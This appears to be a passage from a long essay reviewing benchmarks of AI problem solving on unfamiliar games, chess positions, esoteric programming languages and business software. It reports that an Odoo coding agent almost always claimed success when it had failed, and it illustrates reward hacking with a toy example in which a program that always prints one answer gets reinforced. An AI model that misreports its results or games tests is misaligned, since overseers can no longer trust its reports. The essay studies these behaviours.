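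According to Buntz, the foundation's reason is that the games are bounded and deterministic. There are a few possible actions, each has a fixed effect, and every game has a definite end. Much ordinary work is less predictable and has no clear end. Someone writing the invoice program from section one may find that the client wants something other than what they asked for, or that a tax office has changed its forms. Buntz also describes a trial in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 budgets to do their own research. They could review the literature, write code and run experiments, but they kept pursuing weak ideas, and reviewers rejected their papers. The trial took place before Astra's release, so it illustrates how open-ended work differs from a game better than it shows what Astra can do.

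Long before Astra, when OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that passing the test was not the same as achieving AGI, and that o3 still failed at some very easy tasks. OpenAI could still complain that ARC Prize moves the target whenever a model reaches it, and the foundation does describe the gap between machines and AGI as a moving target, but its reservation about what passing means isn't new. Failing at something people find easy can show that a system isn't general, while passing a test of this kind removes only that one objection.

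Astra's result also raises doubts about ARC Prize's view of language models. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued that these models reason well only where they have enough knowledge of a field and an exact way to check answers during training, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. Less than six months later, Astra beat the human baseline at games designed to require almost no knowledge. If it had practised on many similar games, the result fits the foundation's view, because the developer had supplied both the knowledge and the check. If it had not, its reasoning depends on familiar material much less than the foundation believed. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, but OpenAI could largely settle the question by disclosing what kinds of games it used in training.

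## How models do on other unfamiliar games

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would mean much less if Astra did that well only on ARC Prize's own kind of puzzle. Other researchers have built tests from games with different origins, such as logic exercises, amateur web games and remakes of popular phone games. The newest models in these tests are GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, not Astra, and several of the early results come from models much weaker than newer ones.

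ARC-AGI-3 gives the player no explanation, while most of the other tests explain the rules or at least the controls. Those tests are hard for other reasons, such as opponents, moving pictures or the length of play.

### Games that come with written rules

Programs in General Game Playing competitions get the rules of a game only when play begins. The game description consists of facts, such as where a piece stands, and rules for deriving new facts. A fact about the position disappears after the next move unless a rule carries it forward, so a description of tic-tac-toe has to state that a cross stays where a player put it.

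*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested whether language models could follow such rules in 35 games, not whether they could win. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every right fact and no wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
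|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the position after one move | 95.6 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 31.3 |
| List every legal move | 83.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 14.1 |
| Give the position after five moves | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Choose five legal moves and give the final position | 65.3 | 46.9 | 34.7 | 9.6 |

Small errors add up over several moves. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6 per cent chance of getting each move right, it would get five in a row right about 80 per cent of the time, so accumulated errors explain most of its drop to 73.4 per cent. Its worst results came from games with deeply nested rules, where one rule depends on another that depends on a third.

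The researchers then replaced the names in the rules, so that a model could no longer guess how a rook moves from the word "rook". Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the five-move task fell from 73.4 per cent to 64.3 per cent when the new names were random strings, and to 52.3 per cent when they were unrelated dictionary words. Świechowski and colleagues call the overall decline mild. That seems fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-OSS fell from 38.9 per cent to less than 9 per cent with every kind of replacement. Gemini was evidently reasoning largely from the rules, while GPT-OSS depended heavily on familiar words.

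Even the Gemini models sometimes followed their expectations instead of the rules. The description of a trading game called *farmers* accidentally left out two rules about when players lose their goods, and the models applied them anyway. Experienced programmers made a similar mistake in Soloway and Ehrlich's experiments when they filled a gap in a program with the conventional line of code, even though it was wrong.

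Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, introduced gg-bench, a set of two-player games invented by OpenAI's o1 model. o1 wrote the rules and code for 1,000 games, and 126 remained after the researchers removed those that crashed, never ended or were otherwise unsuitable. For each game, the researchers trained an opponent by self-play and gave it a tree search. The language models being tested read the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves, then chose a move.

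In one of the games, *Isolation*, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, but can't claim a square next to one already taken. A player who leaves the opponent without a move wins. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves. Someone who notices the symmetry doesn't need to search through possible moves, much as Simon and Newell's tennis puzzle is easy once the solver counts the losers.

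Models without extra training in reasoning won few games. Llama 3.3 70B won 7.4 per cent, GPT-4o 8.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.5. Reasoning models did much better, with o3-mini winning 31.1 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 32.5 and o1 36.3. Even so, o1 lost most of the games it had invented. GPT-4o lost mainly because it played poorly, not because it made illegal moves.

For each game, Verma and colleagues chose an opponent that another of their trained programs could beat, and these stronger programs won 91 per cent of the time on average. But the stronger programs had practised the game for up to a million steps, while the language models had only read the rules. A person reading the rules for the first time might also lose many of these games, so the gap between the two kinds of language model is more informative than their absolute scores.

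### Remakes of popular games

*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. Togelius and his colleagues had proposed a test on the 100 most popular commercial games, and this one comes closest to it, but it uses short remakes. The researchers took 100 games from the Apple App Store and Steam charts, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write simplified versions, and played these to correct them. Each of 106 people played ten games, for two minutes per game.

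The seven models were Claude Opus 4.5, the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2, and two that anyone can download, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-VL-32B. They got the same two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while the model looked at recent screenshots, updated its notes and chose its actions for the next second. With these pauses, most models took 20 minutes or more per game.

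The best model scored 8.5 per cent of the human median, calculated as a geometric mean, which gives great weight to failures. For example, if a model scores 30 per cent of the human median on two thirds of the games and 1 per cent, the lowest score allowed, on the rest, its ordinary average is about 20 per cent but its geometric mean is under 10 per cent. The real scores followed roughly this pattern. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 per cent of the games and usually reached 10 to 30 per cent of the human level on the others, though they beat the median person at a few easy games.

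To find out which abilities the models lacked, annotators rated how much each game relied on seven abilities. The models did worst on games that required memory, planning or learning how the game's world works. They also did worse on games that required more abilities at once.

Later models soon did much better. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a harness that shows a model pictures of the game and lets it look back at any earlier frame. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the human median on ten of the AI GameStore games, presumably the ten that Ying and colleagues had made public. The sample is small and the harness helped, but no model had come close to the human median in the original experiment.

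### Scores in the autumn of 2026

Models have shown similar improvement on a larger set of games. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, pausing each game while the model thinks. It measures the share of tasks completed and progress, meaning how far the player got towards the goal. Gemini 3 Flash Preview made 41.9 per cent progress and GPT-5.2 made 40.6, compared with 82.6 for an expert human player. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 62.9 per cent, and Han and colleagues used their own harness to get it past GameWorld's score for a novice human player.

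These games are not very unfamiliar, though. They include 2048, Minesweeper and Pac-Man, which people have written about at length, and the prompt explains the rules and controls.

PlayerBench is probably a better test of how models do on unfamiliar games. In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to turn 568 downloadable web games into a form that a program can score, and set aside 50 of them, with 287 tasks, as PlayerBench. The models were given a short explanation of the controls and one attempt of at most 100 steps at each task. For comparison, 15 people played the games for the first time. The table gives percentages. Models ran at low reasoning effort unless marked.

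| Player | PlayerBench progress | PlayerBench tasks completed | GameWorld progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69.4 (first-time players) | 51.8 | 82.6 (expert) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.7 | 39.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 60.4 | 36.2 | 69.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.9 | 38.3 | 65.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 62.0 | 41.1 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.5 | 23.3 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.3 | 15.7 | 57.3 |

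The strongest models got nearly as far as new human players but completed noticeably fewer tasks. On GameWorld, the expert completed 77.1 per cent of the tasks and every model completed fewer than half. The comparison also favours the models, because the game paused for them while people played in real time. Higher reasoning effort or a better harness might still raise the scores, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. But moving from low to medium effort helped Opus 5.5 a little and GPT-6.1 Sol hardly at all.

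ARC-AGI-3 therefore seems to overstate how well models play unfamiliar games in general, but the remaining gap is much smaller than the results from early 2026 suggested.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether practice on many games helps with new ones. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, to imitate 307 hours of machine play on the other 518 games. Its progress rose from 14.3 to 31.2 per cent on PlayerBench and from 30.0 to 53.1 per cent on GameWorld. This clear transfer between games makes it more plausible that practice on similar games contributed to the ARC-AGI-3 scores. Some of what transferred was skill with the controls. In one platform game, a smaller model given the same training specified how long to hold a key on 47 per cent of its key presses, compared with 1 per cent before training.

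The largest of these tests is PlaySuite, a set of 5,734 independent games that Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026) present in *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence*. They tested fourteen models that anyone can download, including Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL-8B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B. None has more than about 30 billion parameters, so this test provides the least evidence about the best models. The models made meaningful progress in only a minority of the games, and often misjudged positions, chose the wrong controls or failed to correct themselves. Another model scored the play from video on a five-level scale. Its ratings were within one level of a human rater's in 90.4 per cent of comparisons, while two human raters were that close in 93.0 per cent.

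*SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher standard by comparing models with human world records for finishing all or part of a game as fast as possible. In Pokémon Blue, the record for reaching the first badge is about 40,400 frames, or 11 minutes of play. Claude Opus 5 needed about 160,000 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol 283,000 and Grok 4.6 477,000, while Kimi K3 got stuck early.

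The benchmark also pairs famous games with little-known open-source ones of the same type, to reduce the advantage models get from having read about a game. The models came closest to the record in SuperTux, one of the little-known games, taking 18 per cent longer than the record time. This suggests that they didn't need a written guide, though the record in an obscure game may be easier to approach because fewer people have tried to beat it. World records reflect years of practice by many players, so falling short of them doesn't show that a model learns slowly.

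### Chess positions that nobody has studied

Positions within one game can also vary in how unfamiliar they are. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) compared three sets of 500 positions. The first set contains familiar positions, which each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The researchers produced the second set by making ten random legal moves for each side, and the third by placing pieces on random squares.

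The score for each move was how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, with an illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. The original experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5. With little or no reasoning, all three made illegal moves in at least 70 per cent of the scattered positions, and their legal moves there were no better than random ones.

In March 2026 the team repeated the test with two later models from other companies, at their lowest reasoning settings:

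| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14 | 0.2% | 35 | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 207 | 8.2% | 434 | 17.0% |
| Scattered pieces | 729 | 51.6% | 830 | 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues rightly put more weight on the illegal moves than on the average loss, because a strange position may simply be harder to play well, whereas the rules for moving a piece are the same in every position. Chess masters lose most of their memory advantage when the pieces are placed at random, but they presumably still know how each piece moves. However, nearly half of Claude's illegal moves were answers not written as valid chess moves. The models also received each position as a line of letters and numbers, so they may have misread where the pieces stood.

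When GPT-5 could reason at moderate length, its average loss in the scattered positions fell from about 850 to 299. The researchers stress that this was still 25 times its loss in familiar positions, up from 16 times before, and suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it already knows. But the ratio grew because the loss in familiar positions had fallen to only 12, and the absolute improvement was by far the largest in the scattered positions.

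GPT-5 apparently handled most of these positions well and failed completely in perhaps a quarter of them. Its average score of 299 is equivalent to losing about three pawns' worth per move, but the scores varied widely. Their standard deviation was 428, close to the maximum of 458 possible for scores between 0 and 1,000 with that average, so most moves must have lost either very little or nearly the maximum. Later models with full reasoning may do better still, but the March repeat didn't test this because it kept reasoning to a minimum.

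### Which failures are failures of problem solving

Reaction time has little to do with general problem solving, and it doesn't explain most of the gap. On AI GameStore, models did about as badly at puzzles and turn-based games as at games overall. PlayerBench and GameWorld pause the game while the model thinks, so slow thinking can't lower its score. Ouyang and colleagues also made a version that keeps running while the model thinks, and found that speed became a separate difficulty.

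A model can partly get round the limits of its own reaction time by writing a program to play for it. In a trial on 20 games, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write a program for each game that read the positions of visible objects as data and played in real time. The programs completed 82 of 145 tasks. This isn't a fair comparison with playing from screenshots, because the model could revise a program after watching it fail.

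The effects of seeing the screen and remembering earlier play are harder to separate. When Han and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol pictures of the ARC-AGI-3 games instead of grids of symbols, its score on the public games rose from 13 to 47 per cent. This gain may not mean that perception was the main obstacle, because grids worked about as well as pictures in their finished harness, which had a full memory of past frames. A grid takes up about 4,000 tokens and a picture about 300, so pictures may have helped largely by leaving room for more of the game's history. Letting the model look back at stored frames, instead of automatically giving it a few after each action, raised the score from 70 to 94 per cent.

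A model can fail at a game because it perceives the game poorly or because the harness has discarded information it needs, and neither failure shows that it is bad at solving problems. Memory still matters for judging what a machine can do, because repairing an invoice program over several weeks requires remembering what has already been tried. But if adding general-purpose storage removes the failure, the model could already do the reasoning.

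Failures to apply rules or find a strategy are the most relevant to general problem solving. Games with written rules isolate these failures best because they involve no pictures or time pressure, and gg-bench also lists the legal moves. But the results on these games come from older models, including o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer results come mostly from games in which seeing, timing and planning all matter, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap on PlayerBench is due to reasoning.

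One SpeedrunBench result isolates a weakness in newer models. In part of the test, a model writes out every button press for a level in advance, learns how far that sequence got, and revises it up to 200 times, so it needs neither sight nor quick reactions. Given a slow but successful run of 9,498 frames to improve, no model shortened it by more than 12 per cent. But when they started with nothing, five of six models found routes about four to five times faster than their revisions of the slow run. Having a solution that worked kept the models from looking for a much better one. Chess experts make the same kind of mistake when they stick to a familiar solution and miss a better one.

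## Whether models can program in languages they have hardly seen

Researchers can make programming unfamiliar by changing the language, much as they can make a game unfamiliar by changing its rules. A model that can sort a list in Python can use the same method in a language it has hardly seen, but it loses most of the benefit of its practice with the notation. Scores should collapse if programming is mainly knowledge of languages. If it is mainly problem solving, a good programmer with a manual should cope, just as people who know one language usually pick up another quickly. The tasks are small exercises, such as reversing a word, so they require little knowledge of subject matter.

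A language suitable for this test has to be rare, and it helps if it is small enough to describe in a prompt. *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation* (2023) used Isabelle, a language for writing proofs, for both reasons. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) used five esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes and hardly anyone uses for work. The table shows how many projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, are labelled with each language. For comparison, 684,596 are labelled with Python.

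| Language | How its programs work | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands change the numbers in a row of memory cells | 2,028 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any effect | 125 |
| Befunge-98 | The computer moves around a grid of characters in four directions, obeying each one it lands on | 86 |
| Unlambda | There are no variables, only functions applied to other functions | 25 |
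| Shakespeare | The program is a play, and the characters' dialogue does the calculations | 11 |

### A small sum in two languages

Suppose a program receives two digits typed together, such as 34, and has to print their sum, which is always less than ten. In Python this takes two lines:

```
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

In Brainfuck it could be:

```
,>,[-<+>]++++++[-<-------->]<.
```

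Brainfuck has no command for adding two numbers. A program can move one cell left or right, add or subtract 1, read or print a character, and repeat whatever is in brackets until the current cell holds 0. It also represents characters as code numbers, with 51 for the digit 3, 52 for 4 and 55 for 7.

| Part | What it does with the input 34 |
|---|---|
| `,>,` | Reads 51 into the first cell and 52 into the second |
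| `[-<+>]` | Takes 1 from the second cell and adds 1 to the first, until the second is 0 and the first is 103 |
| `++++++[-<-------->]` | Sets the second cell to 6, then subtracts 8 from the first cell six times, leaving 55 |
| `<.` | Goes back to the first cell and prints character 55, which is 7 |

The benchmark's own addition problem is much harder in Brainfuck than this one. Its tests include −50 plus −25 and 999 plus 1, but a cell can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so the program has to store long numbers digit by digit and keep track of minus signs and carries.

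### Eighty problems and five ways of asking

Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems at four levels of difficulty, with 20 at each level. The easiest include adding two numbers, and the hardest include finding the longest rising sequence in a list. A program counts as correct only if it passes all six of the problem's tests. The models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Every method of prompting began with documentation of the language, and there were five methods:

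- the documentation and the problem alone;
- the same with three solved examples;
- up to five rounds of revision, in which the model saw what its program had printed and what it should have printed;
- rounds of revision with a second model explaining the errors in words;
- a chain in which one model planned the method in pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), another translated the plan and a third criticised the result.

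GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, while Qwen and Kimi missed one in each language. GPT-5.4 had the best result in any esoteric language, solving nine problems (11.2 per cent) in Befunge-98 with rounds of revision. No model solved anything above the easiest level in the five esoteric languages, and none solved any problems in Whitespace. Planning in pseudocode did not beat plain revision, which makes sense if the models already had a method but were failing to express it.

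Adding solved examples to the prompt raised scores by less than one percentage point on average. An abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* for the ICLR 2026 conference concludes that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model learned in training and don't teach it anything new. Sharma and Chopra write that the examples gave away no answers, but they list the examples under the same titles and numbers as scored problems. If the prompt did contain three of the answers, it is strange that Kimi solved nothing in Brainfuck.

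Examples did help in a language closer to a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four other rare languages, including Pyth, which is based on Python. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7 to 30.8 per cent because the models could reuse what they had learned about Python.

### Programs that would not parse

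Before running a program, the computer parses it, checking that its text follows the language's rules. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15 to 20 per cent of GPT-5.4's first attempts failed at this stage, while 35 to 60 per cent ran but gave wrong answers. The model typically had the right general method but made a slip such as moving one cell too far. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70 to 100 per cent of its attempts failed to parse.

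Sharma and Chopra attribute this split to how rare the languages are. They think a model never learns the syntax of the rarest languages, while in somewhat more common ones it learns the syntax but can't translate a method into the available commands. Their own counts don't quite fit this, since Whitespace has more public projects than Befunge-98, yet the models did best in Befunge-98 and never produced a valid Whitespace program. The models' habit of writing visible text may better explain the Whitespace failures, because they added formatting marks or an introduction in English even when told to output nothing visible.

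The languages are also hard by design, which makes the low scores difficult to interpret. Sharma and Chopra describe the problems as the same in every language. In Newell and Simon's terms, the start and the goal are the same, but the operators are different. Working out how to add with Brainfuck's eight commands, for example, is a problem in itself. A model could fail because it doesn't know the language well enough or because it can't solve the extra problem the language creates.

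Sharma and Chopra reply that models can do olympiad mathematics, so difficulty alone can't explain scores near zero. But skill at proofs doesn't show that a model familiar with Brainfuck could keep track of dozens of memory cells. They acknowledge that to get a firm answer, researchers would have to invent a small language and vary how much of it a model sees in training.

A comparison with human programmers would also help, but neither *EsoLang-Bench* nor its follow-up has one. One of the two researchers solved most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter, the software that runs the programs. This shows the problems can be solved, but not how long they take or how well an ordinary programmer would do.

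### The same problems with files and a shell

The *EsoLang-Bench* website claims that code generation relies on "training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". Results that the same group published in June 2026 make this claim hard to defend. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on the same 80 problems in all the languages except Unlambda, whose interpreter was too slow.

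Each agent worked through the problems in order, in one long session per language. It could save files, use a shell (a text window for giving the computer commands) and run its programs on its own test inputs without limit. It could submit up to three solutions per problem. After each submission, it received the number of hidden tests passed, out of six, but not the tests themselves. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

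| Model | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, best result from prompting alone | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4, as an agent | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, as an agent | 80.0 | 80.0 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, as an agent | 15.0 | 80.0 | 100 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, as an agent | 6.3 | 13.8 | 88.8 | 21.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, as an agent | 5.0 | 5.0 | 81.3 | 7.5 |
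| Kimi K2.5, as an agent | 5.0 | 6.3 | 31.3 | 2.5 |

These scores are stable. In three separate sessions for each agent and language, the number of solved problems never varied by more than two.

GPT-5.4 went from solving two problems to solving all 80 in Shakespeare, the rarest of the languages. The strongest agents could mostly write Shakespeare programs directly. GPT-5.4 had less information about the tests than in the earlier rounds of revision, which had shown it the correct outputs, but it could now experiment freely and build on its earlier solutions.

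Better documentation may also have helped. According to the agents' reference card for Shakespeare, "You are 72" is invalid because the language builds numbers out of nouns and adjectives. *EsoLang-Bench* prints a sample solution that contains that line, so faults in the earlier materials could account for some of the low scores.

### Writing a program that writes the program

For tasks in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote a program in a familiar language, usually Python, to generate the code instead of writing it directly. The instructions did not suggest this approach, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming.

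Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, including a five-character one that repeats a line of input. The fourth problem was to add two integers, and its handwritten 1,884-character program failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python script that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed all six hidden tests. It reused the script's parts on later problems.

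A generator keeps track of the current memory cell so that the programmer doesn't have to. One of its functions might look like this in simplified form:

```
def add_into(source, target):
    go_to(source); emit("[-")
    go_to(target); emit("+")
    go_to(source); emit("]")
```

`go_to` prints as many arrows as the move requires, and `emit` prints the characters it is given. If the current cell is the source, `add_into(1, 0)` prints `[-<+>]`, the adding step in the small sum above. For cells 14 and 3, it prints the same pattern with eleven arrows each way. Someone writing this by hand could easily miscount the arrows, and a single mistake would disrupt every later step.

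Sharma and colleagues measured how much this strategy mattered by forbidding it in some runs and specifying the generator's language in others. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems the two strongest agents solved.

| How the agent had to work | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| With a Python generator | 64 | 79 |
| With a JavaScript generator | 63 | 77 |
| With a Rust generator | 55 | 79 |
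| Writing Brainfuck directly | 27 | 29 |

The drop is very large, but the ban also took away the shell, so some of the drop could come from losing the shell's other uses, such as scripts that run many tests at once.

It also helps explain the low scores in *EsoLang-Bench*. An agent must know exactly what each Brainfuck command does whether it writes the code itself or has a generator write it, so ignorance of the language can't explain most of the difference between solving 29 problems and solving 79. The generator mainly helped GPT-5.4 by handling the bookkeeping, which would trip up a person too. With prompting alone, the model's best result was five Brainfuck problems, far fewer than 29.

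The argument is even clearer for Whitespace. The strongest agents built a program to generate Whitespace code before attempting the first problem, and GPT-5.4 went from solving none of the problems to solving all of them. Such a generator has to follow Whitespace's grammar exactly, so GPT-5.4 must have been able to learn that grammar. Its earlier programs failed to parse because it wrote the code out directly.

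### Ideas, tools and the ability to use them

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the weaker agents only lacked the right strategy. They gave three of these agents written advice, based mostly on Opus 4.6's sessions, to build a generator, store numbers as digits and test thoroughly. The advice barely helped. In Brainfuck, Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 12 problems, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 5 to 8 and Haiku 4.5 fell from 4 to 3.

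Adding a small library of helper code, with no solutions to the problems, greatly helped two of the agents. Sonnet rose to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini to 53, while Haiku reached only 7. The effect in Befunge-98 is harder to explain. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 11 to 64 there, even though the helper code was just a simple simulator and the agents could already run their programs without limit.

Human programming expertise seems to include knowing many standard techniques. The helper code gave two weaker agents something similar, and they used it well. Haiku's result shows that having these techniques is not enough, because the programmer still has to combine them. Similarly, more chances to test programs helped Opus but left Haiku near the bottom.

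Agents that score similarly on ordinary programming tests can score very differently in unfamiliar languages. Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, which ran in the same harness, scored 79.6 and 73.3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which uses Python projects, but they averaged 86.9 and 24.7 per cent over the four esoteric languages. Haiku's SWE-bench score must therefore depend much more on familiarity with Python and its libraries than on an ability to adapt to any language.

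### Whether the workaround counts as problem solving

The generators are a good example of problem solving as section one defines it. Nobody gave the agents a method for these languages, so they had to choose a strategy, build it and repair it. As in the solution to Simon and Newell's tennis puzzle, representing the problem in a new way makes the difficult search unnecessary. Human programmers do the same whenever they write in a convenient language and let other software translate it for the machine.

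This approach still depends on knowledge, because the agents relied on Python, JavaScript or Rust, which they had practised on an enormous scale. Without a familiar language to generate the code, GPT-5.4 solved just over a third of the Brainfuck problems. Writing programs that write programs is also a standard technique, so the agents may well have learned the idea in training.

The two studies are strong evidence against the view that programming is mainly knowledge of syntax, at least for the best models. GPT-5.4 learned enough of four obscure languages from a short description and its own experiments to solve nearly every problem. The studies are good but narrower evidence of general problem solving, because the models already knew how to solve these exercises in Python and only had to work out how to express a known method in another language. Sharma and colleagues also can't rule out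 that the models had seen some code in these languages, and suggest inventing a new language for a stricter test.

### Coding agents outside software

None of these exercises requires much knowledge of a subject such as tax or manufacturing. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave a coding agent office work instead. There is some reason to expect skill with code to carry over to such work. They cite research in which adding code to a model's training text raised its scores on reasoning tests in ordinary language by up to a relative 8.2 per cent, which would turn a score of 50 into about 54.

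The team, from Agentic Labs, set up a fictional business in Odoo, software that firms use to manage sales, stock, manufacturing and staff. The agent ran on either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 and could do its work only by writing and running code. It had access to the business's database and rough examples of five kinds of record, but no full documentation.

In one task, one customer wants 40 chairs within seven days for at most $12,000, and another wants 30 chairs within ten days for at most $9,000. Company policy requires a gross margin of at least 25 per cent. Both budgets allow at most $300 a chair, so each chair may cost the company no more than $225. The agent has to check the stock, decide what to make and buy, and enter the orders correctly. A program then compares the database with the correct result and checks whether the agent met the constraints, found the cheapest plan, linked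 the records properly and obeyed the policy.

With Sonnet 4.5, the agent reliably scored above 80 per cent on ten easy tasks, such as choosing the cheapest supplier or issuing an invoice. Performance broke down as the number of decisions and constraints grew to five or more of each. Ivanov and colleagues describe the easy results as close to human level, but they didn't test people on the tasks. They also note that people would struggle with some of the harder ones without a computer's help.

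Some failures involved a lack of knowledge about either Odoo or the business. GPT-5's business plans were often as good as Sonnet's or better, but it scored lower because it made more mistakes in the commands it sent to Odoo. In one run, the agent had to remove circuit boards with water damage. It assumed they were in a fridge, searched for a fridge that didn't exist and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away. An employee would have known where the company kept them, but the agent could also have found them by searching the whole stock.

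Other failures are harder to blame on missing knowledge, because the agent had the information it needed and failed to apply it. One task required it to buy only from American suppliers. The supplier records included a country, but the agent's code looked for names containing words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". In another task, it split up an employee's holiday although the rules said that the days had to be consecutive. It also read profit margins and delivery times correctly from the database, then ignored the rules about them.

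The agent almost always reported success, even when it had failed. Odoo returned an error when the code used a wrong field name, but it accepted orders that broke company policy. In the Brainfuck experiments, an agent that had misunderstood a problem found out when its program failed the hidden tests, and could try again. To catch a policy violation in Odoo, the agent had to check its own plan against the rules, which it seldom did successfully.

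## Whether programming is itself a game that machines win by practice

An agent writing Brainfuck could learn from hidden tests whether its program worked, while an agent working in Odoo received no signal when an order broke company policy. Togelius and his colleagues think feedback like that from the tests explains why machines program so well. As NYU Tandon summarises their view, coding is a kind of game with clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback from debugging and testing. Models have mastered it through extensive training on its structure and data, but remain limited in less structured fields.

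On this view, models do solve programming problems and don't just recall the answers, but they got good at it through practice, as AlphaGo Zero got good at Go, so their success is little evidence of how well they would solve other kinds of problem.

Programming is only partly like Go, which has one set of rules and one goal. A programming task can be about almost anything that someone can state exactly, so solving a new contest problem is closer to winning an unfamiliar game than to winning at Go again. The more the problem resembles ones the model has practised, the less it is like an unfamiliar game.

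### How passing a test changes a model

To train a model with tests as the reward, a developer collects programming problems, each with some inputs and the correct outputs. The model writes several programs for each problem, and a computer runs them. A program typically scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. The developer doesn't have to show the model a correct program, but the model must occasionally write one by itself.

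Suppose the model writes programs for the earlier problem of finding how many meeting rooms an office needs. Of these programs, 30 per cent are correct, 60 per cent wrongly handle a 10:00 start before a 10:00 end, and 10 per cent print 2 whatever the input. The only test is the earlier day of three meetings, for which the answer is 2. In this simplified version of training, each round doubles the shares of the programs that pass, then rescales all the shares to add up to 100 per cent.

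| Program | Share before training (%) | After three rounds with one test (%) | After three rounds with two tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 63 | 77 |
| Handles the start before the end | 60 | 16 | 19 |
| Always prints 2 | 10 | 21 | 3 |

With one test, the program that always prints 2 becomes twice as common, because it earns the same reward as the correct program. It fails the second test, where two meetings don't overlap and the answer is 1. Programming differs from Go in that somebody has to think of this second test.

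A machine that practises programming also needs somebody to supply the problems. A Go program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but a commenter on a 2022 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observed that it was much less clear what self-play would mean for writing programs.

### Searching for better programs

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz et al., 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that treats programming as a single-player game and plays it with an adapted version of AlphaZero. Each move adds one machine instruction to a program. The position consists of the program so far and the contents of the computer's memory. The player earns rewards for sorting test inputs correctly and for making the program short or fast.

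AlphaDev found a way to sort three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version the researchers compared it with, and five numbers in 42 instead of 46. For four numbers it only matched the human version. In one case, an earlier step had already put B and C in order, so the smallest of A, B and C was the smaller of A and B, and the program could skip an instruction. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted some of the routines.

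This is real discovery by practice at a game, but sorting suits the method unusually well because the programs are only a few dozen instructions long and everyone agrees on what counts as correctly sorting three numbers.

AlphaEvolve (2025), another Google DeepMind system, works on larger programs. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any version of it. Language models read some of the better versions so far and propose changes. The scorer runs and scores each changed program, and a database keeps the promising ones for the models to build on.

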